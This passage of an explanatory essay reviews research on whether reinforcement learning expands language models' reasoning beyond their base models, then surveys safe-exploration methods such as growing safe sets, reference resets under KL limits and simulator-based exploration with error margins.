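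*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another mechanism that keeps a model close to its starting point. A common training method has the model make several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in 10,000, all of eight attempts fail more than 99.9% of the time. Training therefore almost never reinforces the correct solution, even though the model gives it a nonzero probability.

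The developers of ProRL, a method for unusually long training runs, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can substantially expand a model's abilities in areas where the base model is weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *The Invisible Leash*, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Chance can affect whether a model solves a question it rarely gets right, but it should produce about as many gains as losses.

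ProRL made the model much more reliable. On a graph-colouring task, the trained model was right on its first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for the base model, although both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts shown, so the developers' claim holds for some tasks. On a leg-counting task, however, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024.

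Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that greater reliability on individual steps can itself create a new ability. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The chance of getting every step right predicted success on the whole chain, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse during training, even as the average improved.

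Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. At a success rate of 0.24%, the base model would solve the problem within 128 attempts about 27% of the time. The improvement also requires diverging from the base model. If each step is either right or wrong, raising its success rate from 30% to 70% takes about 0.34 nats of divergence, or 1.7 nats for all five steps, so a budget of 0.02 nats would rule out the improvement.

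Other work from 2026 looks for ways to reach solutions that ordinary training misses. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, found that a model's failed attempts often repeat one dominant strategy when it could use others. Making models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters switch strategies improved their reasoning. Cai and colleagues instead gave their models a teacher's solutions to about 20 hard problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve. In both of these last studies, the models learned from demonstrations of solutions that their own exploration had not found.

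These experiments used fairly small models, and AI systems have since solved problems that no human had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month, OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

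A model can therefore discover things that the people who wrote its training text did not know. But these results do not settle the dispute about base models, because they do not show how often a base model would have found the same proofs, or how close training kept the final model to the base model. A proof can be new even if every step in it is familiar, as in Wang and colleagues' argument.

### Ways to loosen the limit

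**A growing safe set.** An agent can start from a small set of known safe behaviour and extend it as it learns. Suppose the map also had an old bridge. The car could drive one metre onto it, measure how far the bridge sags, and continue only if every plausible model predicts that the next metre will hold and that the car can get back. Prajapat and colleagues' agent explores this way, planning a trip that is safe under every plausible model and reaches an informative state under at least one. If the trip doesn't go as that model predicts, the agent learns from the difference. SOOPER's set of acceptable behaviour also grows as its world model improves.

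The agent's behaviour no longer has to resemble anyone's demonstrations, so its safety depends on whether the model's error bars are correct. Prajapat and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded and that the dynamics are smooth to a known degree. A bridge that collapses without sagging first would violate the smoothness assumption and give the car no warning.

An agent can also earn more freedom through good results. Hu and colleagues' algorithm mixes a learner with the baseline, giving them equal weight at first. It doubles the learner's weight when the baseline, but not the learner, has done clearly worse than the best fixed choice. If the learner's losses exceed a limit, the algorithm raises the limit and restarts with less weight on the learner.

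However, good average results are weak evidence about rare accidents. A thousand drives without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of about 0.3% per drive. Once the learner has all the weight, the baseline provides protection only if the algorithm returns to it after large losses, and by then an irreversible accident may already have happened.

ProRL combines a KL penalty with regular resets that replace the reference policy with a newer one, so small steps can again add up. If the original behaviour policy causes an accident once in a million episodes, a limit of 1 nat allows the following worst case.

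| Period | Highest accident probability with a fixed reference | With a reset after each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 100% |

Useful discoveries benefit in the same way. To keep some protection, engineers would have to test each new reference policy for safety before adopting it, or also limit how far the agent can move from the original policy.

**Exploration in simulation.** In a simulator, such as SOOPER's world model, the car can try the icy ramp at every speed, because sliding into the river does no damage. The real car can then use the river road if engineers know how inaccurate the simulator might be. Suppose the simulated car gets over the ramp at any speed above 42 km/h, and the engineers know that this figure is off by at most 5 km/h. The real threshold is then at most 47 km/h, so the real car can cross at 50 km/h without first testing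 slower, dangerous speeds.

The protection depends on that margin being large enough. Wendl and colleagues likewise assume a known bound on how far the simulator differs from reality when a backup policy comes from a simulator. If the real ice is more slippery than the bound allows, the agent's first real attempt may cause the accident that the simulation was meant to prevent.
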